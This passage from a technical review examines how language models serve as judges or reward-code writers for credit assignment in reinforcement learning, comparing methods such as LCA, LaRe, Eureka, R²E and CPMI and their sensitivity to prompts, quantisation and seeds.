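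In Two-Switch, one of the test environments, a green and an orange agent start in the same room, and a locked door opens only after they have triggered two switches. In one step, green might move towards the left switch while orange moves away from the right one.

1. **Prompt.** LCA describes the step twice, once with green labelled as the "ego" agent and orange as the "teammate", and once the other way round. The prompt also contains the team's goal and the key steps towards it.
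2. **Ranking.** The judge decides whether the ego agent's action helped the team. For green it prefers the state after the move, and for orange the state before it.
3. **Learned potential.** A small network learns a score for each state as each agent sees it, using the same preference formula as Motif. Say that green's score rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and orange's falls from 0.4 to 0.1.
4. **Reward.** Each agent receives its new score minus its old one, so green gets +0.3 and orange gets −0.3. An agent that stays still gets zero.

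The Two-Switch prompt also tells the judge to assume that the teammate will take the best action for the team. Lin added this sentence because two agents that keep reacting to each other's last move can deadlock, with neither committing to a switch. Removing the sentence would change which moves deserve credit, as well as the prompt's wording. Lin reports no training run without it.

The second environment, Victim-Rubble, has one agent that clears rubble and another that heals victims. Here the prompt must explain which rubble blocks the way to which victim. In the third, Pistonball, five pistons move up and down to push a ball to the left.

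### Results with different backbones

Lin tried three language models as the judge and used a hand-written ranking rule as a reference. One of the models was a heavily quantised Llama 3.1 70B, meaning that its weights were stored with roughly 3 to 4 bits each instead of 16 to save memory. This rounding can change the model's answers.

| | Two-Switch | Victim-Rubble | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|
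| State pairs ranked | 4,400 | 2,000 per agent | 1,000 |
| Training steps | 250,000 | 210,000 | 18,000 |
| GPT-4o, one query | Optimal return | Optimal return | Slower, some useful policies |
| Quantised Llama 3.1 70B, one query | Slower learning | Optimal return | Optimal return |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one query | No useful policy | Optimal return | Optimal return |
| Quantised Llama 3.1 70B, two queries | Optimal return | Already optimal with one | Little change |

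Each result is an average over three seeds. The judges' ranking depends on the environment. Llama 3.1 8B was useless in Two-Switch but did better than GPT-4o in Pistonball, where Lin reports that GPT-4o had some difficulty with the physics. The prompts also differed between environments, so the table cannot show whether the task or its description caused the change in ranking.

In Victim-Rubble, the hand-written rule led to slightly slower learning than GPT-4o's rankings did, because it always prioritized clearing the blocking rubble for the orange agent, even when other rubble lay directly in the agent's path.

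Early in training, LCA learned faster than several standard methods, including QMIX and VDN, which divide a team's estimated value among its members. Lin notes that QMIX and VDN improve much faster after a few hundred thousand steps, but LCA's training had ended by then.

### What quantisation does to inferred credit

Lin attributes the slower learning in Two-Switch to quantisation, stating that the quantised 70B model makes more ranking errors than the full-sized one. This is plausible, but Lin did not train agents with the full-sized model or report either model's error rate. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B differ from the quantised model in much more than precision, so they can't serve as controls. The experiment shows that a quantised judge can train good agents, sometimes only after a second query, but not how much quantisation slowed learning.

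CALM offers some further evidence. Pignatelli and colleagues report that Command R+, a larger relative of Command R, answered "false" for most transitions, most probably because of quantisation. Their published scores for this model, all without spaces in the map, suggest that the prompt mattered too:

| Prompt | Successes found, out of 171 | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full screen, subgoals supplied | 2 | 0.02 |
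| Cropped screen, subgoals supplied | 88 | 0.64 |
| Full screen, judge's own subgoals | 125 | 0.79 |
| Cropped screen, judge's own subgoals | 121 | 0.75 |

Low precision alone can't explain a failure that disappears when the prompt changes. Low precision might make a model more sensitive to the prompt, but Pignatelli and colleagues ran Mixtral in a 4-bit version, and its scores had the narrowest range of any model in the main table, from 0.72 to 0.83.

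The precision at which Pignatelli and colleagues ran Llama 3 70B is unclear. They do not mark it as quantised, but at 16 bits its weights would take up about 140 gigabytes, and they limited themselves to models that fit on one 80-gigabyte processor. Anyone who wants to reproduce the drop from 0.66 to 0.16 would need to know which version they used.

### Why a second query helps

Both LCA and its single-agent predecessor, *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, can ask the judge to rank the same pair several times. If a share c of the replies prefers state a to state b, the training error for that pair is smallest when

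score(a) − score(b) = ln(c / (1 − c))

Three votes out of four give a difference of 1.1, and a tie gives zero.

Suppose each reply is wrong 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With one query, 30 per cent of pairs get a score difference in the wrong direction. With four queries, 8 per cent have a wrong majority, and another 26 per cent are tied and add no reward.

Lin simulated this by copying the reference rankings and flipping some of them at random. In Two-Switch, four queries at 80 per cent accuracy raised the return to the optimum. At 70 per cent, one query did not produce a useful policy, but four queries produced some. In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, ten simulated queries at 60 per cent accuracy were enough for nearly optimal returns.

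These simulations assume the most favourable kind of error, whereas real models repeat some of their mistakes. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* also tested a real judge, Mixtral, and found that querying it five times per pair sped up learning in all four environments, with five seeds each. At least part of Mixtral's error therefore varied from call to call.

### Errors that repetition leaves in place

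Repeating a query does not correct a bias caused by the prompt's wording. If a prompt leads the judge to prefer the wrong state in 80 per cent of calls, the majority of five calls is wrong 94 per cent of the time. The judge then looks more consistent, so the learned reward is larger but still favours the wrong state. The proof that inconsistent rankings produce uninformative rewards does not cover this case, because these rankings are consistent.

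*Navigating Noisy Feedback* contains a likely example of prompt sensitivity. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, and the prompt asked the judge to compare the robot's speed in two successive states. With Mixtral and Llama 3 8B as judges, the reward encouraged the robot to go faster instead of just moving forward, and agents did worse than those that received the raw scores as rewards. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of writing a suitable prompt, and think stronger models were less affected. They did not try another wording or include Hopper in the test of repeated queries.

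The learned potential can remove a judge's bias toward answering "yes". The judge in *Navigating Noisy Feedback* answers whether a transition from one state to another is good. A judge that always answered "yes" would rate both the move from a to b and the move back as good. If the dataset contains both moves equally often, these answers cancel and the two states get the same score. In CALM, the same bias would add a bonus to every move.

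Varying the wording across repeated queries could turn some of the remaining bias into disagreement. If one wording favours the right state in 80 per cent of calls and another in only 30 per cent, the combined share is 55 per cent and the reward is small. This works only if the wordings lead to different mistakes, and neither Lin nor the 2024 researchers tried it.

### How much protection the potential gives

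LCA's reward resembles potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged even if the scores are wrong. That guarantee applies to a reward added to the environment's own, but *Navigating Noisy Feedback* aims to do without environment rewards, and Lin's formula for the individual rewards omits the team's reward.

Without an environment reward, there is no original goal for the guarantee to preserve. Ignoring discounting, the rewards in an episode add up to the last state's score minus the first's. If every episode ended with a score of zero, all policies would be equally good. If the last state keeps its learned score, the best policy ends in the highest-scoring state, so a judge that ranks the wrong state highest changes the goal.

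Another gap in LCA is that its rule for agents that stay still could let an agent earn reward without making progress. Suppose green waits while orange's move lowers green's score from 0.6 to 0.2. Green loses nothing because it stayed still. If green later makes a move that brings its score back to 0.6, it gains 0.4, and it could repeat this cycle. Lin does not report that any agent did this, but *Navigating Noisy Feedback* found that the difference reward led to reward hacking without a penalty for each step or a similar correction.

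Even where the conditions hold, wrong scores can slow learning. Single rankings from Llama 3.1 8B had not produced a useful policy in Two-Switch after 250,000 training steps. In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, agents trained with single rankings from Mixtral or Llama 3 8B failed to converge in the two grid worlds with locked doors. In the harder of the two, Mixtral ranked 60 per cent of pairs correctly and Llama 3 8B ranked 58 per cent correctly, compared with 99 per cent for GPT-4 with the same prompt.

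Even correct rankings determine only the differences between scores, so adding a constant k to every score leaves the fit unchanged. In discounted shaping, this subtracts (1 − γ)k from the reward at every step before the end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* shows that a well-chosen shift can speed up learning without changing the preferences between states. Two teams with identical rankings could therefore have different learning curves.

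### Letting the judge choose what to check

Zhang describes a later method, LLM-MCA, that relies even more directly on the judge. A model reads the whole history of a team and writes an assessment of each agent, which the method converts into rewards. PROVER, the method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the judge a smaller role. The judge picks the part of an episode that seems to matter, and new runs from that point determine how much extra credit that part gets. A badly worded prompt can still start the reruns from the wrong point, but the judge's opinion no longer sets the reward. The method requires an environment that can restart from the middle of an episode.

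## Having a model write the reward as code

CALM and LCA asked a language model about individual moves. When researchers instead have the model write the reward as a program before training, any effect of the prompt's wording lasts for the whole run. Variation between calls to the model cannot affect the reward once training has started, because the program always gives the same reward for the same situation.

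### How a few lines of code change the reward

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, printed several programs that a model wrote for a task in which two robot hands lift a pot by its handles. The first program added three terms:

reward = exp(−h) + 2 exp(−d / 0.1) + 0.5 exp(−v / 0.5)

Here h is the total distance between the hands and the handles, d is the pot's distance from its goal, and v is the sum of the pot's linear and angular speeds. Half a metre from the goal, the second term is only 0.013. The third term adds 0.5 at every step while the pot is at rest, but only 0.34 when it moves at a speed of 0.2. The agent therefore loses more reward by starting to lift the pot than it gains by moving it closer to the goal. A later program used exp(−5d) for the distance term, which gives a stronger signal far from the goal, and rewarded stillness only within 0.2 metres of the goal.

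In the first round, no program for this task produced any success. Chang and colleagues do not say whether the reward for stillness was the cause.

The prompt suggested transforming the reward terms with an exponential and a named scale parameter, and all three terms in the first program have that form. A minor tip in a prompt may therefore determine the mathematical form of the reward, but we would need a run without the tip to confirm that it did so here.

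### LaRe: factors from a program, weights from data

In *Latent Reward*, Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) proposed LaRe, a method for tasks where the only reward arrives at the end of an episode. GPT-4o writes a program that measures several aspects of the agent's behaviour, and a small neural network learns how much each aspect is worth.

1. **Prompt.** A role instruction, the same for every task, asks GPT-4o to explain the task, analyse good and bad behaviour, and write a function that returns several evaluation factors. A task instruction gives the goal and the meaning of the numbers in the observation.
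2. **Candidates.** GPT-4o answers the prompt five times.
3. **Summary.** A further prompt asks it to combine the factors from all five answers in one new function and add any important ones that are missing.
4. **Check by execution.** LaRe runs the function on states and actions collected at random, and returns any error message to GPT-4o until the function works.
5. **Spreading the return.** The small network, called the decoder, converts the factors at each step into a reward. It learns by making the following error as small as possible, on average over many episodes:

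(R − Σ f(φ(sₜ, aₜ)))²

R is the reward at the end of the episode, φ is the program, f is the decoder, and the sum runs over all the steps. The agent then trains on the decoder's step rewards.

The decoder offers some protection against a badly worded prompt. It can correct for a program that measures height in centimetres instead of metres or gives a factor the wrong sign, but it cannot restore a factor that the program leaves out.

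Even a program that predicts the return exactly does not determine which step deserves the credit. In the key-and-door example, suppose one program outputs whether the agent holds the key after each of the ten steps. The decoder can give 0.1 to every step with the key, which adds up to the correct return of 1. If another program outputs only the moment the agent picks up the key, the decoder can give the whole 1 to that step. Only the second program avoids giving credit for walking along the corridor. A small change in how the prompt describes the factors could produce either program, and the prediction error would be zero for both.

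### What LaRe's checks achieve

Qu and colleagues recorded how often GPT-4o's programs ran without the execution check. They also measured how closely each number in the raw observation and each factor from the program followed the true reward at each step. LaRe does not receive this per-step reward.

| Task | Programs that ran without the check | Average correlation, raw observation | Average correlation, factors |
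|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents cover six landmarks | 0% | 0.02 (26 numbers) | 0.50 (5.6 factors) |
| Six agents chase prey | 20% | 0.01 (28 numbers) | 0.12 (5.4 factors) |
| Two-dimensional robot runs forward | 40% | 0.22 (17 numbers) | 0.53 (4.8 factors) |
| Humanoid robot stands up | 40% | 0.20 (376 numbers) | 0.49 (5.6 factors) |

With the check, every program ran. On the running task, the average error in the predicted step reward was 0.7, compared with 9.6 and 10.7 for two methods that worked from the raw observation. On a task with a simple robot arm, the corresponding errors were 0.0002, 0.004 and 0.011.

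Leaving out the summary step lowered the agents' returns. The number of candidates made little difference on the two tasks where Qu and colleagues varied it, as long as there were enough. Agents also did worse when the language model wrote the complete reward function without a decoder, which suggests that choosing useful factors is easier for the model than deciding how to combine them.

The execution check finds only code that crashes. In a printed program for the humanoid, a factor meant to measure whether the torso is upright subtracts the absolute values of four orientation numbers from 1. These numbers form a quaternion, a standard way of describing a rotation, and their squares add up to 1. An exactly upright torso scores 1 − 1 = 0, but so does one that is exactly upside down. The program runs without an error, but only other factors, such as the height of the torso, can distinguish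 the two positions.

The five candidates all come from the same prompt, as with repeated queries to a judge, so the summary may still lack a factor that the prompt's wording led all of them to omit.

### Credit functions for teams

*QLLM* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses generated code to divide credit within a team. In QMIX, a neural network combines the agents' separate value estimates into one estimate for the team. QLLM replaces that network with a program that calculates a weight for each agent from the current state, multiplies each agent's estimate by its weight, and sums the results with another term that depends on the state. One language model writes several candidate programs and corrects any that fail to run. A second model chooses among them without training any agents, and its choice serves as a reference for the next round of writing. The final program stays fixed while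 the agents learn. Wording can therefore influence both how the first model writes the programs and which one the second selects. The formula also allows negative weights, which means that an action that looks better to one agent can lower the team's estimate. When that happens, the agents' individually best actions no longer form the best joint action.

### Choosing the best of many programs

LaRe and QLLM choose a program before any agent trains with it, whereas Eureka (Ma and colleagues, 2023) tests its programs by training agents. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Eureka as prompting a model with the task description and the environment's code, obtaining 16 reward programs, and training an agent with each. The best program and its training results go into the next prompt, and the process runs for five rounds. R²E (Chang and colleagues) also uses 16 candidates, but it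 keeps the five best programs from all rounds and revises them with three different prompts.

Sampling many reward programs and keeping the best one can hide the effect of the prompt's wording. Suppose one wording produces a good program 20 per cent of the time and another only 5 per cent. With 16 independent programs, the chance of getting at least one good one is 97 per cent for the first wording and 56 per cent for the second. With 80, both chances are at least 98 per cent. A team that samples few programs could therefore find a large effect of wording where a team that samples many finds none.

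In practice the programs are not independent. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, report that sampled programs are often redundant, and that training an agent with each one wastes computing time. Their method compares the programs' components, such as a term for distance or speed, by both text and meaning. It treats two components as the same if either similarity exceeds 0.95, so a component with new variable names but the same purpose does not count as new. The method discards duplicates and uses a separate numerical search to set the coefficients. On the Isaac Gym robot tasks, it needed about 40 training runs on average to reach its best result, while Eureka needed about 69.

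The coefficients in a reward function affect performance even when its components stay the same. Yang and colleagues found that Eureka's performance fell during the search on 23 per cent of the Isaac tasks. In 75 per cent of those cases, the model had changed only the coefficients.

To measure the effect of rewording a prompt, researchers can run the two resulting programs on the same recorded states and compare the rewards, then train agents with each. Comparing the programs' text is a poor substitute because programs that look different can calculate the same reward, and changing a single number can produce a very different agent.

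### The same task on different backbones

Chang and colleagues ran Eureka and R²E with three language models on two Isaac tasks. In Ant, a four-legged robot has to run forward as fast as possible. In ShadowHand, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The table gives the mean task score and standard deviation over five seeds; higher is better.

| Task | Backbone | Eureka | R²E |
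|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 3.89 ± 0.03 | 6.21 ± 0.67 |
| Ant | Qwen3-Max | 6.59 ± 0.26 | 7.26 ± 0.46 |
| Ant | GPT-5.4 | 6.36 ± 0.70 | 7.26 ± 0.57 |
| ShadowHand | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 0.16 ± 0.09 | 0.56 ± 0.32 |
| ShadowHand | Qwen3-Max | 4.93 ± 1.42 | 8.96 ± 1.42 |
| ShadowHand | GPT-5.4 | 7.90 ± 0.59 | 9.63 ± 1.35 |

Of the backbones, GPT-5.4 scored best on ShadowHand with both methods. On Ant, it scored 0.23 below Qwen3-Max with Eureka and matched it with R²E. The 0.23 difference is smaller than GPT-5.4's standard deviation, so it is better read as a tie. Qwen3-Coder-Flash came last in every comparison, and its programs were almost useless on ShadowHand.

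The choice of backbone model can also determine whether generated rewards appear to beat human-written ones. The human-written reward for ShadowHand scored 6.94. Eureka did worse than this with Qwen3-Max and better with GPT-5.4.

Chang and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that R²E gains more than Eureka from a stronger backbone. When the backbone changed from Qwen3-Coder-Flash to GPT-5.4, R²E gained more than Eureka on ShadowHand (9.1 points against 7.7) but less on Ant (1.1 against 2.5). The paper also gives two standard deviations for Eureka with Qwen3-Max on ShadowHand, 2.32 in the main results and 1.42 in the backbone comparison, although the mean is the same. The second value matches R²E's standard deviation in the main results to four decimal places, so it may be a copying error.

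The gaps were smaller among three newer models. With R²E on Ant, Qwen3.7-Max scored 7.56, DeepSeek-v4-pro 7.64 and GPT-5.6-sol-max 7.99. Alternating the three models between rounds gave 7.75, which was lower than using GPT-5.6-sol-max alone.

MLREF, a method from Liu and colleagues, builds rewards from a stored collection of components. Replacing its backbone model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the older GPT-4o lowered the score on Ant from 12.47 to 10.77. On a task in which two hands open a bottle, the same change lowered the success rate from 0.987 to 0.041. The effect of changing the backbone on an easy task therefore gives little indication of its effect on another task.

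Liu and colleagues also obtained much higher scores for Eureka (12.35 on Ant and 17.11 on ShadowHand) than Chang and colleagues did. But they used a different backbone and their own training length, so the two papers' scores are not comparable.

### What five seeds leave out

After a search, Chang and colleagues take the best program and train new agents with it under five seeds. The resulting standard deviation measures how much agents trained with that program vary, but not how good the program from another search would be.

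Suppose that half of all searches end with a program that scores 8 and half with one that scores 4, and that changing the training seed typically shifts the score by 0.5. A team that finds the better program will report 8.0 ± 0.5. Another team that repeats the whole search has an even chance of scoring about 4, which would seem almost impossible given the reported spread.

Such variation is likely because R²E samples from its model at a temperature of 1.0 to obtain varied programs. Chang and colleagues accept that exact scores will not repeat but say the overall range and comparative trends will. Testing that claim would require running several complete searches rather than retraining one selected program.

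Liu and colleagues run their complete pipeline three times for each task to reduce the effect of randomness in the language model, but they keep only the best result. Each run tests 27 programs, so the total of 81 is close to the 80 that they allow Eureka, and the comparison is fair in the amount of computing used. However, if the runs differ only by chance, a team that runs the pipeline once has a one in four chance of beating the published score. Reporting all three scores would have given a first estimate of how much runs vary.

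The training seed can also change the score a great deal. MLREF's selected program for ShadowHand averaged 11.75 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 9.69, so a single training run could have made the same program look very good or very bad.

LaRe may be an exception. Qu and colleagues include writing the program in their algorithm and run each algorithm with five seeds. The average numbers of factors they report, such as 5.6 and 4.8, are also consistent with five separate programs per task. They do not say whether each seed had its own program, but if it did, LaRe's reported spread covers variation from both writing the program and training with it.

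### Changes to the generation prompt

Qu, Chang and Liu and their colleagues report comparisons for their own methods in which they remove components, change settings or replace the backbone. None of these comparisons tests a reworded generation prompt, and Chang and colleagues deliberately keep the message that describes the task identical in every round.

R²E's three role prompts show that instructions can strongly affect the programs. The Explorer prompt instructs the model to propose unconventional ideas, the Guardian prompt to make cautious improvements to the best program so far, and the Evolver prompt to combine two good programs. On AllegroHand, a task with another robot hand, Explorer programs scored 4.9 on average, Guardian programs 18.8 and Evolver programs 17.7. The prompts give different instructions and examples, so the gap is not a wording effect. Timing may also contribute,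 because R²E uses the Explorer prompt mostly in early rounds and the Guardian prompt mostly in later ones, when there are better programs to start from.

MLREF prompts the model to analyse the task, and in later rounds the previous training results, before it plans or writes code. When Liu and colleagues removed these prompts, the average score over three tasks fell to 53 per cent of the full system's. This shows that the analysis helps, but not whether the prompts' exact wording matters.

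A direct test of rewording the prompt would be practical on the simpler tasks. A complete R²E search on Ant took 48 minutes on four consumer graphics cards and cost 0.36 yuan (about five US cents) in model fees. Running five searches with each of two wordings would take about eight hours. The same test on ShadowHand, where the choice of backbone made the largest difference, would take nearly three days.

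## Scoring steps of mathematical reasoning with several prompt templates

The papers on generated reward code did not test rewordings of their prompts. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) score steps of mathematical solutions with contrastive pointwise mutual information (CPMI). They expected prompt wording to distort the scores, so they average each score over several prompt templates.

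The scores are training labels for a process reward model, a network that predicts process rewards for new solutions. A common way to get such labels without human annotators is to have a language model finish the solution several times from each step and count how often it reaches the right answer. CPMI instead uses the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers, so there is no written verdict to parse.

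### How CPMI scores a step

For a question q, a step s, the right answer A and M wrong answers B₁ to B_M, the score is

[ln p(A | q, s) − ln p(A | q)] − (1/M) Σ [ln p(Bₘ | q, s) − ln p(Bₘ | q)]

The first bracket measures how much the step raises the probability of the right answer. The second term subtracts the average rise for the wrong answers.

The example below uses the question "Three boxes hold 12 eggs each, and 4 eggs break. How many are left?" and the step "3 × 12 = 36". Its probabilities are invented, and it includes two wrong answers.

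| Answer | Probability without the step | Probability with the step | Change in logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (right) | 0.10 | 0.40 | +1.39 |
| 40 (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.69 |
| 8 (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The score is 1.39 − (−0.69 + 0)/2, or about 1.73. A step that doubled the probability of all three answers would score zero.

The wrong answers are essential. Lee and colleagues measured how often a reward model scored a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen incorrect one. The rate was 0.765 when the labels included both terms, but 0.419, worse than guessing, when they included only the first bracket.

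They use four wrong answers per question, which are meant to be plausible ("hard negatives"). To generate them, they include the right answer in the prompt and ask for the result of a mistaken step or, failing that, a number slightly off the right one. They also divide each answer's log probability by its length in tokens. Without this length normalisation, a rise from −8 to −4 in the log probability of a four-token answer would count as 4 instead of 1, and long answers would dominate.

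The score depends on what the model can already work out. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 before the step, even a perfect step adds only 0.05 to the first bracket. Information gain and causal contribution differ in this case, and Zhang warns against treating them as one kind of credit.

Lee and colleagues also derive the score as an approximation to the Jeffreys divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Their derivation assumes the model nearly always gives the right answer after the step. That can't hold for a misleading step, because its score can be negative, while a divergence is always zero or greater.

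### Why wording could bias the score

Lee and colleagues write that phrasing "can bias the estimated step contributions and increase variance", but they do not measure the effect. Liu and Chu (2026) give some reason to expect it in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. They derived an upper limit on how far a model's log probabilities can differ between two prompts with the same meaning. The limit stays high because language models spread similar inputs apart internally instead of grouping them. A high limit does not prove that large differences occur, but Liu and Chu found that the limit correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

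Hua and colleagues attribute much of the reported sensitivity to how answers are graded, including the use of log-likelihood scoring, which measures the probability of particular strings. If the right answer is stored as "1/2" and a template makes the model more likely to write "0.5", the probability of the stored answer falls although the model's mathematics has not changed.

By contrast, *DiffScore* (2026) evaluates summaries with a probability-based score whose correlation with reference ratings varied little across seven templates, with a standard deviation of 0.010 to 0.022. The paper's explanation is that such a score does not depend on the model following instructions. But a correlation over a whole dataset can stay stable while individual scores change, and CPMI uses individual scores as labels.

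CPMI's formula cancels some wording effects. For example, a template that halves the probability of "1/2" both with and without the step leaves the first bracket unchanged. A template distorts the score only if its effect on an answer's probability depends on whether the step is present, and this dependence differs between right and wrong answers.

### The four templates

Lee and colleagues print four templates that they describe as the same instruction in slightly different words.

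| Template | Main instruction | Words before the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Follow the steps methodically. Keep each step concise." | "Let's think step by Step." |
| 2 | "Solve the problem with numbered steps. Be precise." | "Solution (step-by-step)" |
| 3 | "Work through the solution briefly, then verify and conclude." | "Let's proceed carefully." |
| 4 | "Compute step by step." | "Let's think step by step." |

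The templates differ in their instructions as well as their wording. Only the third asks for verification. Only the second asks for "plain digits only (no punctuation)" in numerical answers, which could lower the probability of an answer stored as "1,000".

The templates are otherwise very similar. All four require a last line that begins "The answer is:", and the first and fourth end with cues that differ only in one capital letter. A bias caused by either feature would affect more than one template.

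### What averaging can remove

Call the score under template k

r + b + eₖ

where r is the score without any template error, b is an error common to all templates, and eₖ is the error that template k adds. Let each eₖ have mean zero and variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two templates. The average over K templates then has variance

(1/K²) × [Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²] = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/K

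If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/K. If they are positively correlated, the variance cannot fall below ρσ², no matter how many templates are used. Averaging does not reduce the common error b.

With four templates and a standard deviation σ of 0.6, an invented value, the result depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the average, K = 4 | Lowest possible with more templates | Typical spread among the four scores |
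|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

The last column is the square root of (1 − ρ)σ². When the errors are highly correlated, the four scores agree closely and averaging hardly helps. Close agreement between templates is therefore weak evidence that the score is right.

Several possible errors in CPMI could affect every template. The same model computes the probabilities each time, for the same solution, and Lee and colleagues print only one version of the instruction that generates wrong answers. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) found that models asked to check solutions often rejected valid steps written in an unfamiliar form. If a similar bias affects answer probabilities, rewording the instructions around the solution will not remove it.

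Before training, Lee and colleagues subtract the median score, divide by a measure of spread and convert the result to a label between 0 and 1. If they take the median over the whole dataset, subtracting it removes a shared error that adds the same amount to every step's score, but not one that favours some steps over others.

Averaging over templates also differs from repeating an identical query to a judge. For fixed answers, the probabilities are computed without sampling, so repeating the calculation with the same template gives essentially the same score. Only the generation of wrong answers is deliberately random.

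Royer, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2026) handle answer format differently in *Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain*. They collect correct and incorrect answers from many sampled solutions, then compare the most probable correct answer with the most probable incorrect one at each step. If both "1/2" and "0.5" appear among the correct answers, the score uses whichever is more probable. Their formula does not average over templates.

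### Cost and accuracy

Lee and colleagues used Qwen3-8B-Base to label 80,000 solutions to problems from the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH, then trained a reward model based on the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base. For comparison, they also labelled the same solutions using eight sampled continuations per step, and using process advantage verifiers (PAV), a method that adds the change in a second model's success rate from one step to the next.

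They used two benchmarks of step errors, ProcessBench and PRMBench. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes ProcessBench as 3,400 cases, mostly at competition or Olympiad level, in which a model must find the earliest wrong step or confirm that there is none. PRMBench covers nine aspects of step quality, such as redundancy and consistency. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the reward model chose the best of eight solutions. The table gives time and tokens relative to sampled continuations.

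| Labels | Time | Generated tokens | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench score | MATH500 accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4 |
| PAV | 1.17 | 2.38 | 36.6 | 49.6 | 47.2 |
| CPMI | 0.16 | 0.02 | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.2 |
| CPMI, with continuations for the first step | 0.30 | 0.18 | 36.8 | 60.7 | 49.4 |

The last method addresses noise in the CPMI scores for the first steps, when the model is still far from an answer. Replacing the method's CPMI scores with random numbers lowered the ProcessBench result from 36.8 to 18.7, so the scores carry information about the steps.

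The saving in computation is large and clear, but the gains in accuracy are less certain because Lee and colleagues report no error bars or repeated training runs. CPMI's 2.8-point gain over continuations on MATH500 is 14 problems out of 500. On ProcessBench, plain CPMI did worse than PAV, and continuations overtook CPMI by 37.9 to 35.6 when the researchers trained the reward model to rank steps instead of predicting their labels. For ProcessBench and PRMBench, they also chose the decision threshold that gave the best F1 on each dataset, so those results are somewhat optimistic.

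Even the better reward models missed most first errors. On Omni, the ProcessBench dataset where CPMI outperformed PAV, the model trained on CPMI labels found the first error in 17.5 per cent of faulty solutions and accepted 42.3 per cent of correct ones.

CPMI-based labels also beat continuation-based labels when smaller models did the labelling. The ProcessBench result rose from 28.4 to 36.1 with Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 29.5 to 37.0 with Llama 3.2 1B. Reward models trained on CPMI labels were also better at choosing answers to logic problems, scoring 4 to 7 points higher on three datasets.

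None of these experiments isolates the benefit of averaging over templates. Lee and colleagues varied the number of wrong answers, the training objective and the number of early steps labelled by continuations, but not K or the templates. They did not report how much the scores differed between the four templates, though this would have taken almost no extra computation because they had already calculated each score to get the average. Training a separate reward model on each template's labels and comparing these models with one trained on the average would show whether averaging improves accuracy.

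In the test of the formula's two terms, the full score reached 39.5 on ProcessBench and 50.4 on MATH500, compared with 34.6 and 48.2 for CPMI in the main results. The paper does not explain this difference, and a repeat would also have to resolve it. Lee and colleagues did not train a policy on the rewards, so the effect of template averaging on reinforcement learning is also unknown.

### Several critiques from one prompt

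*CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained policies on a judge's written critiques of the reasoning steps. The judge, a Qwen or Llama model with about 70 billion parameters, received a reference solution and listed the numbers of the wrong steps. The researchers sampled four critiques from the same prompt and combined them by a vote. Each token's reward was 2 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, with 1 subtracted if the vote had marked the token's step as wrong.

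The table gives average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model trained | GRPO, no step penalty | One critique | All four must agree | Two of four are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 13.4 | 13.9 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.8 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3 3B | 21.6 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 34.4 | 33.7 | 34.8 |

Voting helped, but neither rule was best for every model. On Qwen2.5 7B, a single critique already gave most of the gain.

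Like repeated rankings, these votes reduce variation between calls but not the effect of wording, which they can even enlarge. For example, a judge might mark one correct step as wrong in 30 per cent of calls under one wording and 60 per cent under another. If two of four independent critiques are enough to reject the step, it loses reward 35 per cent of the time under the first wording and 82 per cent under the second. If all four must agree, the figures fall to 0.8 and 13 per cent, but this stricter rule also misses more real errors.

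Xie and colleagues acknowledge that wording could influence the judge. They call their prompt "effective and robust across different models and tasks" but report no test of a reworded version. A related paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), tried various templates and found it crucial to choose one that made the judge's replies easier to parse.

One sentence in the CAPO prompt would be a good place to start such a test. The judge must first decide whether the solution is correct, and then review the steps "if the solution is incorrect". A judge that applies "correct" only to the final answer will skip the review when a solution reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, and the faulty steps will receive a reward of 2 instead of 1.

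## Finding the step that made a group of agents fail

CAPO's judge looked for wrong steps in one model's solution. When several agents share a task, one agent's mistake may only show up many steps later, in another agent's work. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "failure attribution" for finding the agent and the step responsible. This is a form of credit assignment that puts all the blame on one step.

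The Who&When benchmark contains logs of 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating language model agents. A program assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and their logs have 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 logs, which have up to 130 steps, come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted team of agents that browse the web and read files. For each log, human annotators named the agent at fault and the decisive step.

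### What makes an error decisive

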